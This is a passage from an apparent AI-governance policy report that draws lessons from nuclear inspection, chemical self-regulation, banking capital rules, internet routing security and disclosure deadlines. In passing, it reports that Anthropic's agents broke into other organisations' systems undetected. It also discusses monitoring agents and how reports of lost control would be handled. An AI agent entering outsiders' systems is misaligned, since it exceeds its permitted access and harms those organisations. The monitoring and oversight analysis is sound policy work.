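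The technical differences are harder to overcome. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently against objective standards. Researchers cannot yet produce similarly conclusive evidence that an AI model is safe by examining its internal workings. A nuclear explosion also leaves no doubt that a country has crossed a threshold, whereas developers disagree about which test result marks a model as dangerous. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, similar uncertainty about a threshold was enough to make cooperation collapse.

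Computer chips are the nearest equivalent to plutonium, because inspectors can count them and large data centres are hard to hide. But anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them, which is not possible with plutonium. Counting chips could therefore help enforce a limit on training large models, but would do much less to control a model after its weights are openly released.

Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead AI development. They observe that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, which makes a limit on arsenals easier to accept. They see no obvious point at which a more capable AI stops being worth having.

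The Incidents at Sea Agreement may be the most useful model, because it regulated behaviour without limiting anyone's capabilities. AI developers could ban their agents from entering outsiders' systems, name a contact for urgent warnings and review incidents together every year. The main obstacle is detecting violations. A ship's crew can see another ship come too close, but when Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed. Developers would have to agree on how to monitor their own agents before they could hold one another to the ban.

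## Evidence from nuclear power, chemicals and banking

Private companies build the most capable AI models, so industries in which companies follow common rules may be a better guide to AI governance than agreements between governments. Civil nuclear power, chemicals and banking are three such industries with long records, and their accidents, toxic emissions and bank failures are frequent enough for researchers to count.

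### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators there made a similar mistake but recovered in time, and nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

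Later in 1979, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, inspect plants and circulate such lessons. Devanney, a blogger critical of the official regulator, credits INPO's success to inspectors who had run plants and knew where to look. A team visits each plant about every two years, and INPO grades it from 1 (best) to 5. The companies' chief executives see how their plants compare, but the grades are not public.

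The executives have good reason to care about one another's plants. The Price-Anderson Act requires each operator to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute through what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls retrospective premiums. An accident at one plant could also turn the public against all the others. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes the result as communitarian regulation, in which a close group of companies holds its members to shared standards.

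INPO can also make poor performance expensive. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. The NRC can go further and order a plant to shut down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

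The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the NRC. INPO had pressed the owner for years to improve, with little success. In 1987 the NRC shut down the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the company then replaced its senior managers.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and by 2010 it usually went a whole year without doing so. Average output rose from under 60 per cent of capacity in 1980 to about 90 per cent, and workers' radiation doses fell to roughly a sixth of their earlier level.

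This improvement was not all due to INPO. The NRC also imposed many new requirements after the accident, staff at newer plants gained experience, and electricity deregulation in the 1990s made each day of lost output more costly. Every American plant belonged to INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. The timing also makes the improvement look larger than it was, because the companies founded INPO just after an unusually bad year.

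The absence of another meltdown is even weaker evidence. American power reactors had run for a combined total of about 500 years by March 1979 and have run for more than 4,000 since. If the danger had never changed and one meltdown had happened at a random moment, the chance of it falling in those first 500 years would still have been about one in ten.

The NRC's supervision had gaps too. In 1996 POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the NRC had not verified 389 important safety improvements that operators claimed to have made, and that another 76 remained undone at at least 62 plants. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage.

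Two organisations that inspect the same plants can therefore overlook the same fault. They also work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). This cooperation helps them exchange information but makes them less independent of each other.

King and Lenox give reasons to doubt that INPO's success would transfer easily. INPO involved few companies, and government regulation limited the competition between them. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete intensely. Unlike nuclear operators, they do not insure one another, and no American regulator can shut them down as the NRC can shut a reactor. Lawmakers could address the last two differences by making developers share the cost of a large accident and by giving a public body the power to stop unsafe work.

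### The World Association of Nuclear Operators and Fukushima

Operators around the world copied INPO's approach in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Like INPO, WANO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect plants and keeps their reports confidential. No global regulator backs it, so its influence depends heavily on each country's authorities.

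In March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, which was built to withstand a wave less than half that height. The water disabled most of the backup generators at once, a common-cause failure, and three reactors melted down. Excellent daily operation could not have prevented the flooding, but inspectors from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) had concentrated on how well staff ran their plants and had paid much less attention to whether a plant's design could survive an extreme event.

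The national regulator did not fill this gap. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had not forced the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, to act on warnings about larger tsunamis. WANO later added emergency preparation and some design questions to its reviews, and shortened the usual interval between them from six years to four.

The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another Japanese company, was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a wave of similar height. Its builders had put it on much higher ground, and it shut down safely. Onagawa's owner had gone beyond what others thought necessary, and a shared minimum standard would still allow companies to do that.

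Blandford and May observe in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* that many developing countries still planned rapid nuclear expansion after Fukushima. As new operators join, the World Association of Nuclear Operators will find it harder to recreate the peer pressure that works among American executives who know one another. Any global association of AI developers would have the same difficulty.

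### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies adopted common rules with much weaker penalties. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent by 1990. In 1989, the industry's main trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

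The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and by the time of the study the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the requirements. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective-action problems in the programme.

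King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The number of firms in Responsible Care rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size making similar products, so that a plant would not count as a poor performer just because it was large or in a dirty line of business.

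Firms that joined tended to pollute more than comparable firms, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left. They concluded that the programme had probably not made members improve faster, but were less sure whether it had slowed them down.

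Their explanation was opportunism. A careless firm can join and look like a careful one if outsiders cannot see what either does. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others.

The industry's toxic emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued to improve at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public pressure onto non-members. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the programme achieved for the industry as a whole.

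### Later studies of Responsible Care

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of a later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger questioned King and Lenox's data. Some plants reported output changes so inconsistently that a 20 per cent fall might appear as 0.8, 8 or 80. Firms that chose to join may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their later emissions.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated the effect of joining a self-regulation programme by using reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant in question. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join without directly changing how much its plant in Louisiana polluted. The published version covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution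 by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants, equal to about four years of the average decline.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents, or about 15 per cent of the same baseline. The larger estimate assumes that regulatory pressure over pollution influences whether a firm joins but has no direct effect on its accidents. This assumption is doubtful because a firm under such pressure may become more careful in general.

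Even so, the programme might plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its workers, so the company gains directly from advice on preventing one, whereas emissions mostly harm other people. By this reasoning, voluntary AI standards are more likely to stop agents from damaging a developer's own systems than to stop criminals from using its model to attack a hospital.

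The industry responded to its critics by changing the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative on a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification, which was closer to what King and Lenox had recommended.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have had effects too small to detect in these samples.

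Certifiers may have achieved little because they could confirm that a company had a management system without requiring it to pollute less. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes also need outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and a forum for revising the rules. Audits under the White House Accord have a similar weakness, because each company writes its own standards.

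### How banks came to share the same risks

Chemical companies could join a common programme without changing their behaviour much. Banks did change theirs to fit common rules, and the changes helped make them vulnerable to the same losses.

The Basel accord of 1988, an agreement among banking supervisors from leading economies, required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Ordinary home loans had a weight of 50 per cent, so a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 it lent. From 2002, American regulators gave a weight of 20 per cent to securities with the highest credit ratings, including those backed by mortgages, so a bank that swapped its home loans for these securities needed only $1.60 of capital for every $100 it held.

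Banks in many countries bought these securities. A few agencies rated most of them, using models that greatly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices. Many banks also estimated their own risk using market data from the same calm years. When house prices fell, banks lost money at the same time and tried to sell the same assets, which lowered the prices of those assets further. *A simulation of the insurance industry*, which studies insurers that share risk models, notes that similar portfolios can make such sales more damaging in insurance too.

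*Why the micro-prudential regulation fails?* (Zhou, 2010), a working paper from the Dutch central bank, shows how a capital rule can make banks alike. In the model, two banks can each invest in a safer project, a riskier project and a risk-free asset. Without a rule, the bolder bank puts more money into the riskier project. The rule limits the loss each bank may risk, and Zhou assumes that banks cannot quickly raise more capital, so they must change their investments. Each bank then chooses the most profitable mix that the limit allows, whatever its attitude to risk.

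Suppose two banks can invest in a safer project, which returns 5 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and a riskier one, which returns 11 per cent with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. Suppose also that their attitudes to risk lead the bolder bank to put 70 per cent of its money into the riskier project and the more cautious bank to put in 25 per cent. The correlation between the two banks' returns is then 0.8. If a regulator allows each bank at most a 1 per cent chance of losing more than a tenth of its portfolio, both put about four-fifths of their risky investments into the safer project, and the correlation rises to 1.

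The rule still makes this system safer. The chance of losing more than a tenth falls from 18 to 1 per cent for the bolder bank and from 6 to 1 per cent for the cautious one. The chance that both lose that much together falls from about 5 to 1 per cent. Zhou finds that a capital rule can raise the risk to the whole system in other circumstances, especially when extreme losses are more common than in this example. The loss of variety matters most when the banks start out very different. A common rule for frontier developers might therefore reduce variety only slightly if they already build and test their models in similar ways.

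### The regulator's dilemma

Banks can also become alike without a common rule. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) models banks that spread their money over several assets. Diversifying makes each bank safer, but if all of them diversify in the same way, they become more likely to fail together.

In a simple example of the problem, two banks can each invest in two unrelated assets. A bank that puts all its money into one asset loses $60 million in 10 per cent of years and $120 million in another 1 per cent. A bank fails if it loses $60 million or more. If it divides its money equally between the assets, it takes only half of each asset's loss.

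| How the two banks invest | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail | Average number of failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in a different asset | 11% | 1.2% | 0.22 |
| Both divide their money equally | 3% | 3% | 0.06 |

Each bank prefers to divide its money because this cuts its own risk of failure by almost three-quarters, but it more than doubles the chance that both fail. A regulator should still prefer equal division unless a double failure does more than 11 times as much harm as a single one. A double failure could be that harmful, because when only one bank fails, the other can take over its customers.

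Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways from one another. The AI equivalent would be to reward developers for using different evaluators and testing methods. Each developer has a good reason to hire the contractor with the best reputation, but if they all do, they share its mistakes, as four developers did with Irregular.

### Weak rules or common rules

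Some people blame the banking crisis on weak rules, whether or not banks followed the same ones. Before the crisis, the international minimum for common equity, the most reliable form of capital, was 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The Basel III reforms raised it to 7 per cent, including a buffer that banks can use in bad times. With more capital, many banks could have survived the same mistake about mortgages.

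Canada offers some support for this view. Its banks followed the Basel rules, but its regulator required more capital than those rules did and limited each bank's total assets relative to its capital, regardless of the assets' risk weights. No Canadian bank failed in the crisis. However, Canada also had fewer risky mortgages and no comparable collapse in house prices, so stricter rules were not the only difference.

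The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported in 2009 that American regulators oversaw individual institutions and that none was responsible for the stability of the whole financial system. IMF research published in 2010 warned that a duty to monitor systemic risk would not change regulators' incentives unless they also received tools to reduce it. Without such tools, regulators may keep a failing bank open too long.

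Weak rules and shared rules probably caused different problems. Low capital left banks with little protection against losses, and shared risk weights encouraged many of them to misjudge the same assets. Canada's extra limit reduced both problems because it did not depend on the weights. A minimum standard for AI could similarly include a simple safeguard that applies regardless of a model's test scores, such as monitoring all agents during cyber evaluations.

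### FINRA as a model for an AI standards body

The planned standards authority for frontier AI is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, licenses brokers, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, mainly through fees.

The law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong to FINRA, so an expelled firm loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA thus has both the compulsory membership that Responsible Care lacked and a public regulator like the one that backed INPO.

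The planned AI authority would lack the government oversight that makes FINRA effective. A developer could refuse to join and keep selling its models. King and Lenox add that competition law often limits an industry association's power to punish companies that break its rules.

Two layers of supervision can also fail together. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years, and the SEC investigated him several times, but neither exposed his fraud before he confessed in 2008. One reason was that his fraudulent investment business lay largely outside FINRA's jurisdiction. An authority that tested only AI models awaiting release could similarly miss what agents do inside AI companies.

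### A proposal to supervise AI like the banking system

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a paper from July 2026, proposes supervision of exactly these internal systems. After 2008, bank regulators added rules that look at risks shared across many banks, known as macro-prudential rules. Mehta wants the same for AI and matches six parts of Basel III to new rules for developers:

| In banking | Proposed equivalent for AI |
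|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and independent audits for riskier models |
| Stricter rules for banks whose failure would endanger the system | Stricter rules for AI developers of similar importance |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls when capabilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure of risks | Disclosure of computing power, test results and incident counts |
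| Plans for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Technical experts at central banks | Technical experts in a government AI unit |

In one layer of the system, developers' staff, outside testers and researchers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists who are independent of the developer and have an agreed plan for that kind of emergency. The coordinator would also look for connections that no single developer can see, such as a shared cloud provider or a trick that defeats the safeguards of two companies' models.

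The other layer would set safeguards according to three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do. It multiplies the model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach, meaning how many systems and people it could affect. Autonomy and reach each range from 0 to 1, relative to the highest level seen so far in the industry. The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model fail, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access. The third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with high potential for damage or a low safety score would need stronger controls.

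Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours of testing by an independent expert who can only use the public interface count for as much as 200 hours with full access to the model. This gives developers a reason to open their models to evaluators. But hours of testing are a poor measure of safety, since a skilled tester may find problems in a day that others miss in a month. Mehta accepts that the weights need calibration and that repeated tests of the same weakness should count for less.

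A more serious problem is that Mehta scores each developer's autonomy relative to the leader. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous in a year, the scores would not change. The measure would miss a danger building up across the whole industry, which is what macro-prudential supervision exists to detect. Mehta would also track dangerous-capability tests and progress on standard agent tasks, which might reveal the change, but a fixed scale would be safer.

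Relaxing controls in calm periods is also harder to justify for AI than for banks. Regulators let banks draw on their extra capital in a downturn so that they can keep lending. If AI progress slows, the models already in use remain as dangerous as before. Mehta argues that rules which sometimes loosen are more likely to survive changes of government, but loosening them would be safe only if developers kept the safeguards on existing models.

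Mehta expects developers to manipulate the measures, as banks did when they chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Basel regulators responded with a floor. If their standard method gives a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank cannot use its own model to report less than $72.5 billion. Mehta similarly wants standard tables for scoring AI models, with developers publishing both the standard score and their own. This preserves some variety in scoring, but an error in the standard tables would still affect every developer.

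Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Accountants can check a bank's balance sheet and investors constantly reassess its risk, but nobody can audit a model's capabilities in the same way. AI can also advance within weeks, and central bank lending cannot protect society from a dangerous model. Precise-looking ratios could therefore give false assurance. A powerful coordinator might also misuse the information reported to it, so Mehta would restrict how it could use reports and make its powers subject to regular renewal by lawmakers.

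The system would begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the two American agencies Mehta suggests as coordinator can compel developers to report incidents. It could therefore have the same weaknesses as Responsible Care, and it is open to the IMF's objection that monitoring without powers leaves incentives unchanged. It would still be useful if it revealed which suppliers and faults developers share, because they need that information to deliberately diversify their safety methods.

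Mehta proposes testing the idea with exercises, such as a simulated theft attempt by an insider, and comparing responses under the new system with those under current practice. Governments could run these exercises before giving the coordinator any new powers. They would learn whether warnings reached the right people sooner, but only experience with real models could show whether the safeguards were strong enough.

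## Evidence from internet governance

The internet has no coordinator like the one Mehta proposes for AI. Telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and many others run tens of thousands of separate networks, which share only technical protocols for exchanging data, names such as wikipedia.org, and the numerical addresses that identify machines. The non-profit ICANN coordinates the names, and five regional registries hand out the addresses. Within national law, each operator decides on its own equipment, prices and most of its security.

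### Standards without power to compel

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an organisation of engineers that anyone can join, writes most of the internet's core protocols. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains how it decides by "rough consensus". The chair of a working group asks who cannot live with a proposal, and why. If the group has properly considered an objection and has a good reason to go ahead anyway, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees. The number of supporters does not settle the matter, so a hundred people in favour and five against may not amount to rough consensus if nobody has addressed the five's objections.

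One stubborn participant therefore cannot block a standard, as they could if unanimity were required, and a majority cannot outvote a sound objection. Resnick also warns against horse-trading, in which two engineers each drop a valid objection to the other's proposal, leaving both problems in the standard. AI companies negotiating a joint standard could easily do the same by dropping valid objections to each other's weakest safeguards.

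The IETF cannot force anyone to use its standards, but operators adopt the basic protocols because a network without them cannot exchange data with the others. Operators' practices vary much more when they can ignore a recommendation and stay connected. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) examined how operators publish one kind of security record and found only a few practices that most of them followed, despite official recommendations.

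### How one network can take another's traffic

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. The protocol has no built-in way to check these announcements, so a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else. If two announcements conflict, routers use the one that covers the smaller block of addresses.

RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructs, minute by minute, how YouTube's traffic ended up in Pakistan on 24 February 2008. Pakistan wanted to block the site, and at 18:47 Pakistan Telecom announced a range of 256 YouTube addresses as its own. PCCW Global, which connected Pakistan Telecom to the wider internet, passed the announcement on. Routers prefer the announcement that covers the smaller range, and YouTube's own covered 1,024 addresses, so routers around the world sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. The false route reached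 its full spread within two minutes.

YouTube took about 80 minutes to respond. It first announced the same 256 addresses and then, 11 minutes later, two even more specific blocks of 128. PCCW Global withdrew the false route at 21:01, a little over two hours after the start. One network's mistake became a worldwide failure because another network did not check it, but the companies involved ended it without waiting for a central authority.

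### Certificates and filters

Since 2012, operators have been able to guard against such mistakes with the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed route-origin certificate that names the network allowed to announce it. The certificates protect against false routes only if other networks check announcements against them and reject any that conflict.

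Adoption of certificates has been steady but slow. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) found that certificates covered 35 per cent of the address space in use in May 2022 for IPv4, the older type of address. On 1 May 2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported that a majority of IPv4 routes had certificates for the first time. According to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), 60.3 per cent of IPv4 routes matched a valid certificate in February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* puts coverage at 65.6 per cent of announced IPv4 blocks on 26 July 2026. These sources measure slightly different things, but together they show that coverage is rising.

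Some of the latest increase probably came from China, where coverage rose from 4 to 81 per cent between April and July 2026. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* attributes the rise to the national registry, which published certificates for the country's main internet providers. A central body dealing with a few large companies thus reached a level of coverage in under four months that voluntary adoption had not reached worldwide in 14 years, although it could use tools that others had developed in that time. Central action can also spread a mistake quickly. Kentik notes that a faulty certificate once disconnected all of North Korea, whose internet consists of four small blocks of addresses.

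Filtering lags far behind certificate publication. APNIC reports that only 26.6 per cent of its measurement points were on networks that reject false routes. Operators publish certificates first because it is easy, carries little risk and protects their own addresses. They put off filtering because it might block legitimate traffic. Du and colleagues add that false routes more often harm an internet provider's customers than the provider itself. This resembles the hazard externality among AI developers.

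Partial filtering still helps a great deal. Kentik found that false routes now rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject them. A few well-placed operators can therefore protect many careless ones. Restraint by most AI developers does not protect the public in this way if even one releases a dangerous model.

The shared safeguard has also created a new way for networks to fail. In January 2024, a hacker used the leaked password "ripeadmin" to enter the registry account of the telecoms company Orange España and altered its certificates. Many of the company's real routes then looked false, so other networks rejected them and its customers lost their connections. Kentik (2025) points out that the attack worked only because those networks were filtering routes.

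A flaw in the checking software could do wider damage. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) cites a measurement in which one program, Routinator, accounted for 72 per cent of use and the next most popular for 21 per cent. If Routinator crashed everywhere, most networks would lose their protection but stay connected, because routers normally accept routes that have no certificate. A fault that made genuine routes look false would be much worse, since it could disconnect many networks at once.

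### Whether members of a voluntary scheme behave better

Network operators founded the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) in 2014. Internet providers that join must register their routes, keep their contact details current and stop their customers' false route announcements from spreading. The Internet Society, a non-profit that hosts the scheme, sends members private reports on their compliance but does not publish the names of those that fall short.

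Du and colleagues compared members with other networks in May 2022:

| Measure | Members | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Address space covered by certificates | 58% | 30% |
| Small networks whose own routes were all validly certified | About 60% | 25% |
| Medium-sized networks whose own routes were all validly certified | 41% | 24% |
| Large networks that passed on no routes that conflicted with certificates | 46% | 36% |

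There were only 24 large members, so the difference in the last row could be due to chance. The gap in certificates is too large to be chance, but it does not prove that membership made networks more careful. Careful networks may be more willing to sign up. Coverage among members rose sharply after 2020, when the scheme opened to cloud companies and large, well-protected networks such as Amazon's joined. An earlier measurement, in *Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018), also suggested that members filtered more strictly, but it has the same limitation.

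About 95 per cent of the internet providers in the scheme met the rule on registering routes, and 83 per cent of all members met the rule on filtering. But nearly half of the members passed on no customers' routes and so complied with the filtering rule automatically. Among the rest, the rate was about 69 per cent. None of the 24 large members complied fully, although the typical one fell short on only 2.5 per cent of the customer routes it passed on. Large networks have many customers to check, and their filtering matters most to everyone else.

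Some of these failures persisted because nobody had told the right person about them. Du and colleagues wrote to six large operators that had broken the rules. Five replied, and two of them fixed the problem before the study appeared. Two of the respondents did not know that the private compliance reports existed. Problems found by the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could persist for the same reason if the findings reached only one team.

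MANRS members do worst on a measure that almost entirely benefits other people. Attackers can overwhelm a website with traffic that carries forged sender addresses, and the network where the traffic starts can block it. MANRS recommends that internet providers do this but doesn't require it. Du and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found no evidence that members were more likely than non-members to block such traffic. *Martians Among Us* (2025) identified 6,922 networks that had passed on traffic with addresses that should never appear on the public internet. Of these, 359 belonged to MANRS, and 124 of those were already known not to block forged addresses. Responsible Care had a similar split between accidents and pollution.

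### Deadlines for repairing software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software have long disagreed about whom to tell. Some published at once, so that users could protect themselves and the company would feel pressure to fix the flaw. Others told only the company, which might then leave it unfixed for months. Coordinated disclosure emerged as a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the company time to fix it, and then publishes.

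People who agreed to give vendors time to fix a flaw before publishing it still disagreed about how long to wait. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a fixed deadline of 90 days in 2014. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys information about flaws from researchers, allowed 120 days. Google (2015) defended having a deadline by arguing that skilled attackers often already know about a flaw when a researcher finds it.

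The deadline affected companies whether or not they agreed to it. In January 2015, Project Zero published a flaw in Microsoft software two days before the company was due to repair it, and soon did the same to Apple, as eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported. Google then allowed a short grace period for companies that had a repair almost ready. In 2021 it began to withhold technical details for 30 days after a timely repair, to give users time to install it. Willis (2025) describes a trial policy under which Project Zero also announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected, but gives no details of the flaw. Google took about seven weeks to disclose its own Gemini incidents in 2026, so a similar rule for AI would have alerted other developers much sooner.

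Repairs became faster. Willis (2020) recalled that some repairs took more than six months when Project Zero began. Schoen (2022) found that the average repair time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. Of the flaws reported from 2019 to 2021, companies repaired 84 per cent within 90 days and another 10 per cent in the grace period.

The improvement between 2019 and 2021 is less impressive than it first appears. About two-thirds of it comes from a mixed group of companies and software projects that each received relatively few reports and had only 14 flaws among them in 2021. Schoen also warns that Project Zero may have looked at different companies in different years. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together, with the 2019 mix of reports held constant, the average fell only from 68 to 62 days. Every flaw in these figures also had a deadline,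 so they are not evidence of how fast companies would have worked without one.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared publicly known flaws with undisclosed ones. It estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the programmer's blog Shape of Code, analysed data from the same researchers and concluded that repairs took 35 per cent longer when only the company knew. This seems to be a misreading of the blog's model, which estimates how quickly repairs appear and shows them appearing about 35 per cent faster for privately reported flaws. The model fits the data poorly, and researchers may have reported the most serious flaws privately, so the result does not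 refute the 2010 paper, but it does make the benefit of publicity less certain.

Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes an analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. The analysis found that releasing attack code before a fix existed did not make companies fix flaws faster and gave criminals a head start. Disclosure deadlines, by contrast, probably work mainly as a threat, because a company can avoid bad publicity by acting in time.

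Project Zero could set a deadline on its own because it controlled information that companies wanted to keep private. An outside evaluator of AI models would have the same influence only if its agreement with the developer let it publish after a fixed period. Some flaws in AI models may have no reliable fix, and publishing them at the deadline would mostly help attackers unless the developer could restrict the model.

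### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections to websites, and much of the internet depended on it by 2014. Version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, let a computer test whether a connection was still live by sending a short message for the other end to repeat. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

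Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, became public on 7 April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that 24 to 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable, including at least 44 of the 100 most visited. It was a common-cause failure, since competing companies with separate security teams had all relied on the same few lines of code. Variety in software limited the damage, because websites that ran Microsoft's server software or versions of OpenSSL from before 2012 were unaffected.

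No rule determined who should get an early warning, and companies learned of the flaw at different times. Google found it on 21 March and repaired its own servers that day, but told OpenSSL's developers only on 1 April. The network companies Cloudflare and Akamai also heard before the public did. Cisco and the makers of the Ubuntu operating system learned of it along with everyone else.

Attacks began within a day of the announcement. The 500 most popular sites had all repaired the flaw within 48 hours, but smaller operators were slower, and progress largely stopped after two weeks. Almost two months after the announcement, 3 per cent of encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable. To test whether a direct warning would help, Durumeric and colleagues contacted the operators of vulnerable servers in two waves. Operators in the first wave were 47 per cent more likely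 to repair the flaw than those not yet contacted. Someone with a list of exposed organisations can therefore reduce harm with little effort by warning them, even without any power over them.

Companies worth billions of dollars used OpenSSL, yet before Heartbleed the project received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some contract income, and had one full-time developer. This is an example of Hirshleifer's best-shot problem, because one well-maintained library can serve everybody and each user can wait for another to pay. Within weeks of Heartbleed's announcement, the Linux Foundation launched a fund to which Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others each pledged $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Google and the developers of the OpenBSD operating system also created their own versions of the library, which added variety but divided the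 maintenance work.

AI developers that share a free safety test or monitoring tool will likewise be tempted to leave its upkeep to one another. They could fund such tools jointly without agreeing on any threshold for stopping a release. However, the OpenSSL fund came only after the failure, and the sums were so small that cost can hardly explain the delay.

### What AI developers gain from common rules

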